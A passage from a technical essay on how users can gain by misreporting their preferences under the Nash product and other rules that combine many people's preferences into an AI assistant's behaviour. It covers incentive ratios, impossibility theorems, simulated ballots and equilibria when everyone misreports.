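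A user can gain by claiming to fear risk when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, explain that a more risk-averse player may then need better terms to accept the gamble. Suppose the fallback is a refusal, which both users value at 0. User 1 values behaviour A at 1 and behaviour B at −k, while user 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. If the mix shows A with probability p, the rule maximises (p − k(1 − p))(1 − p), which gives p = (1 + 2k)/(2 + 2k). A more risk-averse person weighs losses more heavily relative to gains, so her k is larger. Raising k from 1 to 3 raises A's share from 0.75 to 0.875.

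### How much a liar has to know

Of these lies, claiming to be neutral about risk requires the least information. A risk-averse person bargaining over a fixed dial position benefits from it whatever concave report the other side makes, whereas the benefit of the other lies depends on what other people report.

A free-rider has to know that the popular behaviour will do well without her. In the example with five voters, suppose the two who like only x turn out to like only a different behaviour, z. Honest ballots then give z a probability of 0.4 and x, y₁ and y₂ 0.2 each, so the first voter's utility is 0.4. If she hides her liking for x, the rule drops x and gives y₁ and y₂ 0.3 each, so her utility falls to 0.3.

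Shifting intensities can require even more precise knowledge. User 1's claim of 0.41 on setting S worked because user 2's true weight on it was 0.40. If his weight were 0.42, the same claim would lose her S and leave her with about 0.17. She could more cautiously claim 0.45, which gives her 0.82 and works as long as user 2's weight is below 0.45. She would give up about half of the possible gain for a much wider margin of error.

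Lackner and colleagues conclude that free-riding is less attractive than it first appears. When a group settles decisions one after another, a free-rider can use up her extra influence too early. In one of their examples, with a rule that favours the worst-off voter, a voter who reports honestly gets her way in three of five decisions. If she instead pretends to oppose the unanimous choice in the second decision, she wins the third but loses the fourth and fifth, so she gets her way in only two. In their simulations, free-riding carried a significant risk of such losses, although gains were more common. For rules that settle all the decisions together, they show that it is computationally hard to determine whether free-riding is possible.

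The computational obstacle largely disappears when the Nash product chooses a mix. Ordinary software can quickly maximise a sum of logarithms over probabilities, so a participant who has everyone else's ballots can test possible ballots of her own one by one. Her main difficulty would be getting the others' ballots, but she may not need all of them, since anyone who uses the current assistant can see which behaviours are already common.

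### Choosing the outcome outright

A liar who fully knows the other side's preferences can do far more. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) considers a bargain between two people and calls an outcome admissible if both prefer it to no agreement. He shows that under the Nash product, such a liar can force the choice of any admissible outcome. She only has to declare that every other outcome is worse for her than no agreement. Her preferred outcome is then the only one that appears to benefit both.

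Suppose user 1 values A at 1, a compromise C at 0.6 and B at 0, while user 2 values A at 0.1, C at 0.7 and B at 1. Both value the fallback, a refusal, at 0. If both report honestly, the rule always shows C. If user 1 keeps A at 1 but reports −10 for both B and C, the rule always shows A. Her true utility rises from 0.6 to 1, and user 2's falls from 0.7 to 0.1, just above the 0 he would get from a refusal.

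A smaller lie would not be enough, because the rule can mix options. If she declared −1 instead of −10, the best mix would still show B about 19% of the time. Armstrong notes this complication and proposes lowering the other utilities further.

Armstrong's follow-up post, *Lying in negotiations*, extends the argument to any bargaining rule that depends only on the two people's utilities and the disagreement point. It now counts an outcome as admissible if some utility function for the liar would lead the rule to choose it, and she can get that outcome by claiming to have that function. The argument assumes that she knows the other person's true utilities and that he reports them honestly. If both lie as in the example, the usual result is the fallback. Fixing the disagreement point from outside doesn't help, since the liar never has to change it.

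A liar's ability to choose among the admissible outcomes is harmless if the one she likes best is the one honesty would bring, so the general argument is less damaging than it sounds. Armstrong gives the example of a random dictator, a rule that picks one person by lottery and lets her decide everything. A liar can control what happens when she wins, but she would choose what she truly wants, so she has no reason to lie. The rule also gives up most of the gains from compromise. But under the Nash product, the liar's favourite admissible outcome is usually not the one honesty would bring.

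Armstrong suggests hiding one's preferences, or dealing with many partners so that a single false report has to work against all of them. Hiding reports would also make lying harder for an assistant's users. Having many users offers less protection, because they all share one decision. A liar can still impose A on any number of honest users, provided A leaves each of them better off than the fallback. If she is wrong about even one of them, there may be no mix that satisfies everyone, and the rule then has nothing to choose from.

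A developer can block the extreme version by refusing to accept ratings below that of the fallback. In the example, the lowest rating user 1 could then give B and C is 0. If she declared 0 for both, the rule would show A about 56% of the time and B otherwise, leaving her with 0.56, which is less than she gets by being honest. She can still gain by rating C at 0.35 instead of 0.6, which makes the rule mix A and C and gives her a true utility of about 0.73. She can't get much more than that, because user 2 is now sure of at least half of his maximum. The proof by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen that a liar can at most double her utility also assumes that reports are never negative. With this floor, a user who truly finds an answer worse than a refusal can't report it.

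## Why no fair and efficient rule makes honesty always optimal

People can gain by lying under the Nash product, and switching to another fair and efficient rule would not solve this problem, even if people submit only approval ballots. With at least four behaviours and six participants, any rule that turns approval ballots into a behaviour mix must be unfair, be inefficient, or sometimes reward a false report. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) conjectured this in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences*, and Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*.

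Efficiency means that no other mix makes someone better off and nobody worse off. For example, it rules out ever showing y when everyone who likes y also likes x and somebody likes x but not y. Positive share means that everybody gets more than zero utility. This requirement is very weak, since a rule that shows a minority's behaviour once in a million cases meets it. Strategyproofness means that no participant can gain by casting a false ballot, whatever the others report.

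### A proof with five voters

The proof is short for rules that treat all voters alike and all behaviours alike. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) gave it in a later talk with the same title. The proof uses the earlier free-riding example, except that one of the two voters who liked only x now also likes a fourth behaviour, w. The honest ballots are {x, y₁}, {x, y₂}, {x, w}, {x} and {y₁, y₂}.

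Swapping y₁ and y₂ gives the same five ballots in a different order, so the rule must show the two equally often. The last voter likes only y₁ and y₂, so positive share requires the rule to show at least one of them, and therefore both. The first voter dislikes y₂, so her utility is below 1.

Now suppose the first voter reports {y₁, w}. Swapping y₂ and w leaves the new ballots unchanged, so these two behaviours get the same probability, q. If q were positive, the rule could move q from y₂ to x and q from w to y₁. The voter who likes only x would gain, and the other four, according to their ballots, would each gain q on one behaviour and lose q on another. An efficient rule must therefore set q to zero and show only x and y₁. The first voter truly likes both, so her lie raises her utility to 1.

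Three familiar rules each lack one of the three properties. Showing whichever behaviour has the most approvals is efficient and strategyproof, but unfair because it ignores the last voter. The conditional utilitarian rule assigns each voter a fifth of the probability and puts it on whichever behaviour she likes that has the most approvals, splitting it if there is a tie. This rule is fair and strategyproof, but inefficient because it still gives y₂ and w a probability of 0.1 each after the lie. The Nash product is fair and efficient, but not strategyproof because the liar gains.

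| Rule | First voter's utility if honest | Her true utility after the lie | Condition the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 1 | 1 | Positive share |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.90 | 0.80 | Efficiency |
| Nash product | 0.87 | 1 | Strategyproofness |

### Removing the symmetry

The five-voter proof doesn't cover rules that favour certain voters or behaviours, for instance when breaking ties. To cover these rules too, Brandt and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether many yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. The solver didn't have to handle exact probabilities, because whether a mix is efficient depends only on which behaviours have a nonzero probability in it.

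The list was still too long at first. For six voters and four behaviours, there are about 11 million combinations of ballots and about 170 million yes-or-no variables, according to Schmidtlein's (2021) seminar slides on the paper. The researchers therefore began with rules that treat all voters alike, for which 81 combinations were enough to produce a contradiction. They then dropped that assumption and searched only those 81 and their rearrangements among the six voters. The final proof uses 386 combinations.

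The proof starts with the ballots {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Positive share requires the rule to give weight to both b and c. Efficiency forbids giving weight to both a and d, because moving equal amounts from a to b and from d to c would help the first two voters and hurt nobody. Suppose the rule gives no weight to d. If the third voter's true ballot were {a, b, c}, she could report {a, b} and get a utility of 1. A strategyproof rule must also give her a utility of 1 when she honestly reports {a, b, c}, so it must give no weight to d then either. The proof keeps changing ballots in this way until it returns to the starting ballots and reaches a contradiction.

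The solver needed only a weak form of strategyproofness, which forbids lies that raise the liar's utility from below 1 to exactly 1. The conflict therefore remains even if a developer tolerates gains that leave the liar's utility below 1. It also remains, at least for rules that treat all voters alike and all behaviours alike, if people can hide likes but can't invent them. If they can invent likes but not hide them, the rule that gives priority to the worst-off person is both efficient and strategyproof, according to Brandl and colleagues. The Nash product isn't strategyproof even then.

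The theorem doesn't apply to very small problems. Duddy (2015) proved in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* that a proportional form of fairness is compatible with efficiency and strategyproofness if there are at most four participants or at most three outcomes. With approval ballots and only two behaviours, A and B, the Nash product itself is strategyproof. It divides the probability in proportion to the number of voters who approve only A and the number who approve only B, so a false ballot can only move the mix away from what the voter wants.

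### Random dictatorship

Approval ballots allow more strategyproof rules than rankings do. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people can submit any ranking of three or more options, the only strategyproof rule that chooses a unanimous favourite whenever there is one is random dictatorship, the lottery in Armstrong's example. In 1980 the economist Aanund Hylland extended the result to rules that ask people to report their full utilities.

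Random dictatorship picks one person, with fixed chances, and follows her wishes, so she has no reason to lie, though a second account would double her chance of being picked. With nine users who want A and one who wants B, the rule shows A 90% of the time, just as the Nash product does. But it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the earlier example, where half the users want A, half want B and everybody likes C almost as much as their favourite, random dictatorship never shows C, so everyone gets 0.5 instead of almost 1.

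Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, summarises the older results as a conflict between efficiency, strategyproofness and treating all participants alike. With approval ballots, the rule that shows the behaviour with the most approvals meets all three, so the conflict returns only when a fairness condition such as positive share is added. Moulin describes the conditional utilitarian rule as a variant of random dictatorship in which a randomly drawn participant chooses the most popular of the behaviours she likes. This rule was more than 90% efficient in numerical experiments with random ballots, so making honesty optimal may often sacrifice little efficiency.

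A similar conflict arises when each person reports an ideal division of a budget. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) proves that no rule for such reports has all three properties of efficiency, strategyproofness and proportionality. A natural generalisation of the Nash product is again efficient and proportional but not strategyproof.

### Strategyproof training in "impact space"

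*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI training. It describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's "impact" is a list of numbers that measures how far its answers lean towards each feature compared with picking answers at random, averaged over the questions that users will ask. Each person's utility from the model is then a weighted sum of these numbers. The possible impacts form a convex set, and combining people's preferences means choosing a point in it.

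A rule is strategyproof exactly when the other participants' reports determine a menu of outcomes for each person and the rule gives her the one she likes best. This holds for any convex set of outcomes, so it also covers the five voters. Under the Nash product, the first voter's menu, given the other four ballots, includes a mix worth 1 to her, but her honest ballot selects one worth 0.87.

One family of strategyproof rules settles each question separately, by a vote that counts which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Random dictatorship is in this family, and a developer can at least approximate its average results with a single model whose answers vary. Ordinary RLHF is also in the family if annotators always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those that users ask. Annotators then cannot exaggerate, because they already choose their preferred answer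 every time. If their choices are noisier, they can gain by exaggerating.

These rules choose the best result when everybody agrees, but this is a much weaker condition than efficiency. In the earlier example, one user cared mostly about setting S and the other mostly about setting T. Random dictatorship gives each user their way on both settings half the time, so each gets a utility of 0.5. Under the Nash product, they get 0.8 and 0.6.

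Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the attainable sum of utilities. In the worst case, a small group feels strongly about something and a large majority leans weakly the other way. The Nash product also ignores the overall scale of people's preferences, so this result isn't a reason to prefer it.

The loss was limited in the data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But some of the 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers would do worse under random dictatorship than if the model picked answers at random.

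### Where the Nash product does reward honesty

The Nash product is strategyproof for some problems in which people divide private goods, meaning things that only one person can use. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2020) studies goods that can't be split, each worth either 0 or 1 to each person. The rule first gives as many people as possible something they like, then maximises the product of their utilities. It breaks ties by maximising person 1's utility, then person 2's, and so on, and it doesn't hand out goods that nobody wants. The paper proves that this rule is group-strategyproof, which means that no group can misreport together in a way that benefits every member.

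Suksompong and Teh (2022), in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations*, extend the result to the weighted Nash product. They also show that a stronger version, which rules out lies that help at least one member of a group and hurt none, fails even with equal weights. For example, suppose person 1 likes goods a and b, person 2 likes only a, and person 3 likes only b. The rule gives b to person 1 and a to person 2. If person 1 claims to like only a, she gets a and person 3 gets b. The lie helps person 3 and leaves person 1 no worse off, but person 2 now gets nothing.

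*Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, finds that for two people, only the Nash product with a particular tie-breaking rule satisfies all six of a set of conditions that includes strategyproofness.

When goods are divided among people, honesty is optimal because a person who denies liking a good gives up her claim to it, and one who falsely claims to like a good can gain only something useless to her. An assistant's users all share its behaviour, so a free-rider still gets what she claims not to want, and her false ballot can redirect other people's support towards other behaviours she likes.

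### Two positive values

The strategyproofness result for private goods depends on one of the two possible values being zero. Aziz and Brown show that the Nash product stops being strategyproof when each person can have two different positive values for goods, whether or not the goods are divisible. Suppose two people share three divisible goods, a, b and c. Person 1 values a at 2 and b and c at 1 each, while person 2 values a at 1 and b and c at 2 each. If both are honest, person 1 gets a and person 2 gets b and c, for utilities of 2 and 4.

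If person 1 claims to value all three goods at 1, she appears to gain less from a than she does. The rule then gives her a and a total of half a unit of the other two goods, because the product of reported utilities, (1 + t) × 2(2 − t), is largest when she receives t = 1/2 of them. Her true utility rises to 2.5 and person 2's falls to 3. If values could only be 0 or 1, she could understate a's value relative to the other goods she wants only by reporting 0 for a, which would give up her claim to it.

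In *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods*, Bu and Tao (2024) construct a different, randomised rule for the case where goods can take only two possible values. The rule is efficient, makes honesty optimal on average, and leaves nobody envying another person's bundle once one good is removed from it. They prove that no such rule exists with three possible values, even for two people and even if the fairness condition allows more goods to be added or removed when bundles are compared.

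### Obvious lies

Some lies under the Nash product require no knowledge of other people's reports. Economists call a rule obviously manipulable if some lie improves the best or the worst result a person could get across all the reports others might make. Psomas and Verma (2022) prove in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* that every rule that maximises the Nash product for indivisible goods is obviously manipulable, whatever the number of people.

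The simplest case has two people and two goods. Person 1 values *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, and the rule breaks ties in her favour. If she is honest and person 2 claims to want only *a*, she gets *b*, so her worst result is 1. If she instead claims to want only *a*, her worst result rises to 2, because she gets *a* whatever person 2 reports. When person 2 reports any value for *b*, the rule can satisfy both people only by giving *a* to her, and when person 2 also claims to want only *a*, she wins the tie.

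The argument relies on goods that people can't split, so it fails for a behaviour mix. With n participants, zero disagreement points and approval ballots, maximising the Nash product gives every honest participant a utility of at least 1/n. No lie can guarantee more. If everyone else approves only one behaviour, which the liar dislikes, the assistant shows other behaviours at most 1/n of the time, however she votes. An honest participant can also already get the maximum utility of 1, if the others share her tastes. Lying can therefore help only against particular ballots.

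## How much one liar can gain

In the free-riding example with five voters, the liar raises her utility from 0.87 to 1, a factor of about 1.15. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which any participant can raise her true utility by lying, across all possible sets of honest reports. If the ratio is 1, the rule is strategyproof. If it is 3, no lie more than triples the liar's utility, but some lies come arbitrarily close to tripling it.

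The impossibility theorem excludes a ratio of 1 for rules that are efficient and give everyone a positive share. In May 2026, Aziz and colleagues proved that the Nash product has a ratio of exactly 2 when it chooses a mix. The result covers approval ballots and any other concave reports, as long as they are never negative and not zero everywhere. Utilities that average over behaviours, as in most of the examples, count as concave because their slope is constant.

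An earlier example comes close to the limit. In a group of ten users, the dissenter raised her utility from 0.1 to 0.19, a factor of 1.9, by reporting her value for behaviour A as 0 instead of 0.1. If there are n users and the dissenter values A at 1/n, the same lie multiplies her utility by 2 − 1/n, which approaches 2 as n grows.

### Why no lie more than doubles

Let p be the mix the rule chooses when everyone is honest, and let uⱼ be participant j's true utility. The proof starts from the inequality used earlier to check the five-voter example. For any other mix q, the sum of the ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) over all n participants is at most n.

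This holds because p maximises the sum of the logarithms of the participants' utilities. If the rule moved slightly from p towards q, the logarithm of participant j's utility would change at a rate of at least (uⱼ(q) − uⱼ(p))/uⱼ(p), which is her ratio minus 1. At a maximum these rates can't add up to more than zero, so the n ratios can't add up to more than n. Economists call a mix proportionally fair if this is true for every alternative q. According to Cookson and colleagues, when utilities are linear, the proportionally fair mixes are exactly those that maximise the Nash product.

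In the ten-user example, p always shows A, and the lie leads to a mix q that shows B a tenth of the time. The nine users each have a ratio of 0.9 and the dissenter has a ratio of 1.9, so the ratios sum to 9 × 0.9 + 1.9 = 10. A liar can therefore have a high ratio only if the other participants' ratios are low, and the rest of the proof limits how far she can lower them.

Let q be the mix the rule chooses after the lie, and let w be the mix it would choose if the liar stayed away. Since q is the best mix for the reports that include the lie, the same inequality shows that the ratios uⱼ(w)/uⱼ(q), with the liar's claimed utility in place of her true one, add up to at most n. Her own ratio can't be negative, so the ratios of the other n − 1 participants also add up to at most n, and their average is at most n/(n − 1). A product of n − 1 positive numbers is never larger than their average raised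 to the power n − 1, so the product of the others' ratios is at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹. This bound is about 2.58 for ten participants and always stays below e, or about 2.72. Whatever she reports, one person who joins therefore reduces the product of the others' utilities by less than a factor of e.

The mix w maximises the others' product, so that product is at least as large under w as under p. Moving from p to q therefore also reduces it by less than a factor of e, which means the product of the others' ratios uⱼ(q)/uⱼ(p) is above 1/e. The average of these n − 1 ratios then exceeds e^(−1/(n−1)), which is larger than 1 − 1/(n − 1), so they add up to more than n − 2. If the liar had at least doubled her utility, all n ratios would add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality.

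Rounding up to e shortens the proof but makes the bound slightly looser. If we keep the exact power, the same steps show that a liar among n participants can gain at most a factor of 2 − 1/n, which is 1.5 for two participants and 1.9 for ten. The dissenter's lie achieves exactly this gain.

### Several liars together

Aziz and colleagues also show that no group of participants can more than double every member's utility by misreporting together. With s liars, the product of the others' utilities falls by at most a factor of eˢ. The averaging step then shows that the liars' own utility ratios sum to at most 2s, so their average gain is at most a factor of 2.

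One member can gain more if others accept less. Suppose nine users want A and one wants B, and she persuades two of the nine to report that they want only B. B's share rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which triples her utility, while each helper's utility falls from 0.9 to 0.7. She would presumably have to compensate them. The result applies only to people who already take part, so it doesn't limit what someone can gain by opening extra accounts.

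### The same limit for private goods

Computer scientists first found the factor of 2 in markets. *How profitable are strategic behaviors in a market?* (Chen, Deng and Zhang, 2011) introduced the incentive ratio for Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. For many standard utility functions, the outcome of such a market maximises the Nash product weighted by the buyers' budgets.

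Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, proved that a buyer can at most double her utility by lying if all buyers treat the goods as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. The limit is also 2 if each buyer needs the goods in fixed proportions. Under a further condition on the substitutes, which linear utilities meet, a buyer who holds a share e of all the money can multiply her utility by at most 2 − e. If n buyers have equal money, the limit is 2 − 1/n, the same as for a shared mix. Buyers with more money can gain proportionally less because they already get a larger part of what they want.

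Bei and colleagues proved that the ratio is also 2 for dividing a resource such as land, where people can lie about both where its value changes and how valuable each part is. The two-person version of their example of a large gain has three divisible goods. Person 1 values the goods at 2, 1 and 0, while person 2 values them at 0, 1 and 1. With honest reports, person 1 gets only the first good. If she instead claims that the first good is almost worthless and that the second is worth slightly more than the third, she still gets the first good, because person 2 doesn't value it, and she also gets almost all of the second. Her true utility rises from 2 to nearly 3, a factor of almost 1.5.

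In some markets, there is no limit to how much a liar can gain. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) studies participants who bring goods to trade instead of money, and finds that the ratio is infinite for two standard families of utility functions. With one of these families, a liar can make another participant's goods worthless, leaving that person with no purchasing power. Under the Nash product, each participant's weight is fixed in advance, so other people's reports can't reduce it.

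### Other rules allow much larger gains

A limit of 2 is lower than the limits for several other rules proposed for the same task. The maximum payment rule, for example, gives each of n voters control over 1/n of the probability. It gives the behaviour with the most approvals the shares of everyone who approves it, then sets those voters aside and repeats the process with the rest.

In an example that Aziz and colleagues use to test this rule, 47 of 100 voters like only a, 3 like a and b, 48 like b and c, and 2 like only c. Behaviour b has the most approvals, 51, so it gets a probability of 0.51, which leaves 0.47 for a and 0.02 for c. If one of the two voters who like only c also claims to like a, then a ties with b at 51 approvals. If the tie is broken in favour of a, it gets 0.51, and the remaining 49 voters all like c, which gets the other 0.49. The lie raises that voter's utility from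 0.02 to 0.49, a factor of 24.5. Under the Nash product, honest ballots already give c a probability of 0.40.

The fair utilitarian rule also gives each voter a share of 1/n to assign, but it increases the weight of voters still waiting for their turn. In one example with 101 voters, a lie multiplies the liar's utility by 48. Under both rules, the possible gain grows in proportion to the number of voters.

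Under the rule that gives priority to the worst-off person, the possible gain grows instead with the number of options, m. In one of the paper's examples, with 16 voters and 10 options, a voter gets a utility of 0.25 if she votes honestly. If she approves only one of the seven options she likes, her utility rises to 1, because the rule then picks only options she likes.

The table compares the rules for approval ballots. The efficiency column gives the factor by which everyone's utility would have to grow to guarantee that the result counts as efficient. The fairness column gives the corresponding factor for average fair share, which requires that if all members of a group approve a common behaviour, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate.

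| Rule | Incentive ratio | Efficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | at most about the cube root of n | grows with n |
| Nash product | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-off first | grows with m | 1 | grows with m |
| Fair utilitarian | grows with n | 1 | grows with n |
| Maximum payment | grows with n | grows with log n | 2 |

Only the Nash product has a fixed limit in all three columns.

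### Whether another rule could do better

Aziz and colleagues prove that an incentive ratio below 2 is impossible for three classes of rules, each of which includes the Nash product. The first contains all rules that guarantee average fair share. The second contains rules that apply a strictly concave, increasing function to each person's utility and maximise the sum, as the Nash product does with the logarithm. The third contains rules that are efficient, treat all voters alike and all behaviours alike, and do not change their choice when a behaviour that receives no probability is removed from the ballots. These rules must also satisfy a weaker form of fairness, under which the behaviours liked by at least one member of a group together receive at least that group's share of the probability.

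The proof for strictly concave functions uses ballots like these. Six voters choose among the behaviours a, b, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The first three like {a, y₂, y₃}, {a, y₁, y₃} and {a, y₁, y₂} respectively, the fourth likes {b, y₁, y₂, y₃}, and the last two like only {b}. Every behaviour has exactly three approvals, so the voters' average utility is 1/2 under any mix. A strictly concave function favours equality when the average is fixed, so the rule gives everyone exactly 1/2, which is possible only if it shows a and b half the time each.

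If the fourth voter hides her liking for b, then a and the three y behaviours are interchangeable, because four voters each like three of the four. The rule must therefore divide whatever it doesn't give to b equally among them. The liar truly likes three of these four as well as b, so her utility is at least 3/4. Under the Nash product, b gets 1/3 and her utility is 5/6, about 1.67 times what she would get by reporting truthfully. With more voters in the same pattern, this factor approaches 2.

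With approval ballots, maximising the sum of utilities has an incentive ratio of 1, but a rule very close to the sum, such as raising each utility to the power 0.99 before adding, again has a ratio of at least 2. In the six-voter example, the plain sum is the same for every mix, so even a slight curvature decides the outcome.

The result for the class with the weaker form of fairness matters less in practice because its examples have to be very large. The construction needs 900 voters and 872 behaviours to reach a factor of 1.9. The three classes also leave out some efficient rules that guarantee everyone a positive share but nothing more. The impossibility theorem shows that such a rule can't have a ratio of 1, but its ratio might be between 1 and 2. A developer who is willing to give up some efficiency can go below 2 by mixing the outcome with a uniform lottery.

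### Simulated ballots

The worst case may be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also measured gains on artificial ballots. For each of three models of how people vote, they generated 1,000 sets of ballots at each of ten electorate sizes, from 10 to 100 voters, always with 10 options. In the independent model, each voter approves each option with probability 0.3. In the spatial model, voters and options are random points in a ball, and voters approve the options near them. In the ranking model, voters' rankings vary randomly around a common ranking, and each voter approves the options above a random cut-off.

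For every set of ballots, the researchers tried every false ballot that each voter could cast and recorded the largest gain. With 100 voters, this can mean running a rule about 100,000 times for a single set. The table shows the average of these largest gains for 100 voters and the percentage of sets in which at least one voter could gain by lying.

| Rule | Independent | Spatial | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
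| Nash product | 1.12 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.11 (100%) |
| Worst-off first | 1.74 (97%) | 1.74 (100%) | 1.73 (99%) |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 (92%) | 1.14 (75%) | 1.10 (70%) |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 (99%) | 1.79 (89%) | 1.29 (90%) |

Under the Nash product, somebody could almost always gain by lying, but the largest gain in all 30,000 sets multiplied a voter's utility by only 1.64. Under the maximum payment rule, one voter could have multiplied her utility by 37. The researchers suggest that manipulation is so common under the Nash product because a fair rule gives every voter some influence, which she can misuse.

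In two of the three models, a liar's average gain was slightly lower under the fair utilitarian rule than under the Nash product, and honesty was optimal for everyone more often. However, the largest gain under the fair utilitarian rule was a factor of 7, so the Nash product is still the safer choice against someone who looks for exceptional cases.

These figures overstate what a typical liar would gain, because they assume that she knows everyone else's ballot and picks the best possible lie, and they count only the voter best placed to profit. Someone who guesses wrong about the other ballots can lose by lying. The simulations cover only approval ballots, so they don't measure how much people gain by shifting intensities. They also stop at 100 voters, partly because of computing time and partly because a single voter matters less in a larger electorate. The researchers consider lies by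 groups more plausible there.

Chen and colleagues found gains of at most a factor of 1.15 in simulated markets for private goods. Their simulated buyer tried 1,000 random lies per market instead of searching for the best one, so these results are weaker evidence that gains are small.

### What the limit doesn't cover

The factor of 2 applies to utility measured from the rule's zero point, so its practical meaning depends on where the developer sets that point. In the earlier example with two opposed users, the developer added a constant of 1 to both reports, and user 1 could raise A's share from 0.5 to almost 1 by exaggerating. With the constant included, her utility rises only from 1.5 to almost 2, well within the limit. But she has taken nearly everything the two users were bargaining over, so the guarantee gives no real protection when the constant is large.

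The theorem also doesn't apply to people who claim a better fallback than they have, because subtracting the claimed fallback makes some of their utilities negative. With ten users, the dissenter who claimed a fallback of 0.5 raised B's share from 0.1 to 0.55, a factor of 5.5. The guarantee also requires concave utilities. Suppose nine users want the fixed dial from the earlier example on risk to be as low as possible, and a tenth wants it as high as possible. If their utilities at position p are 1 − p and p, the rule sets p = 0.1. If the tenth user claims her utility is p⁹, which isn't concave, the rule sets p = 0.5, and she gains a factor of 5. A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore fix the fallback, reject negative ratings and accept only concave reports.

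Aziz and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may deter people from lying in practice, since learning the others' preferences and computing a good lie could take more effort than the lie is worth. This is plausible for an ordinary annotator with little at stake, but less so for a company that wants an assistant to recommend its products, for example, because it might pay a lot to double a small share of the recommendations.

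The incentive ratio compares the liar's own outcomes with and without the lie, so it doesn't measure what other people lose. When the dissenter among ten users rounds her 0.1 down to 0, she gains 0.09, while the other nine lose 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total. With 1,000 users and a dissenter who values A at 0.001, the same lie gains her about 0.001, while the others lose about 1 in total, a thousand times as much.

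The proof shows that the product of the other voters' utilities always stays above 1/e, or about 37%, of its value under honest reporting. But the lie can affect them very unevenly. In the five-voter example, one honest voter loses 0.27 while another gains 0.14.

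## When everyone misreports: the outcome of mutual lying

Most examples so far had one liar among honest participants, but when everybody lies, some of the lies can cancel out. Economists study this as a distortion game, in which each participant chooses a utility function to report, the bargaining rule picks an outcome as if the reports were true, and each participant judges that outcome by her true utility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no participant can gain by changing only her own.

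Several outcomes may tie under the reports, so the game also needs a way to break ties. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each participant proposes an outcome along with her report, and the rule picks the average of the proposals if that average is among the tied outcomes.

### One good

In the simplest game, two people divide one good and may report only concave utilities. Crawford and Varian found that each person does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other reports, so both claim it and each gets half. In 1977, Kannai studied the case of several goods, where both people's rankings of the bundles are already known. According to Gómez, Kannai found that each person should report the least concave utility function that fits her ranking.

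Honest reports would not always produce the equal split. In the earlier dial example, user 1, whose true utility at position p is the square root of p, moved the dial from 1/3 to 1/2 by claiming to be risk-neutral. This lowers user 2's utility from 0.67 to 0.50, and he cannot gain by lying because his true utility is already linear. Gómez concludes from an example with the same numbers that the game favours whoever is able to lie.

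Gómez also shows that there are many equilibria if people may report non-concave utilities. He assumes that when the reported utilities don't form a convex set, one person gets everything by coin toss. Any dial position that both users like at least as much as the toss can then be an equilibrium. Here, those are the positions from 1/4 to 1/2. A user who can commit to a report first can choose among them. If both users claim too much, they get the coin toss, which is worse for each of them than the honest result.

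### Several goods

With several goods, people can also misstate how much they value one relative to another, and no single report is best against everything the other person might say. Sobel found equilibria by imagining a market in which both people have the same amount of play money, and prices are such that the bundles they like best among those they can afford add up to exactly what is available. Neither person may ask for more than the whole supply of a good. Sobel proved that every allocation this market produces under the true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. Kıbrıs explains that the equilibria in which both people report linear utilities produce only these allocations.

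The earlier example with two settings, S and T, fits this model because the users divide the cases for each setting between them. User 1's true weights are 0.8 on S and 0.2 on T, and user 2's are 0.4 on S and 0.6 on T. When both report honestly, user 1 gets S and user 2 gets T.

Now suppose both users falsely claim weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Every division that gives each user half of the total then ties, and the tie-breaking proposals can select the one that honest reports would have produced. User 1 can't do better with another report. The Nash product guarantees user 2 at least half of his reported maximum, so user 1 can get at most one setting's worth of cases, and she prefers S. By the same reasoning, user 2 can't do better than T.

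However, this is only one of many equilibria:

| Weights on S and T that both users claim | User 1's true utility | User 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the first row, user 2 is honest and user 1 copies his weights and gets a sixth of T as well as all of S. In the last row, he copies hers. Each user would prefer the other to be honest, and the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

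Kıbrıs extends the result to any number of people who start with some of every good and keep what they have if bargaining fails. The converse then requires interiority, meaning that everyone prefers having some of every good to having none of one. The result holds for every rule that, judged by people's reports, is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than if bargaining fails. Under these conditions, the Nash product has the same equilibria in linear reports as any other such rule, though these equilibria do depend on what people own at the start.

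### Goods that everyone shares

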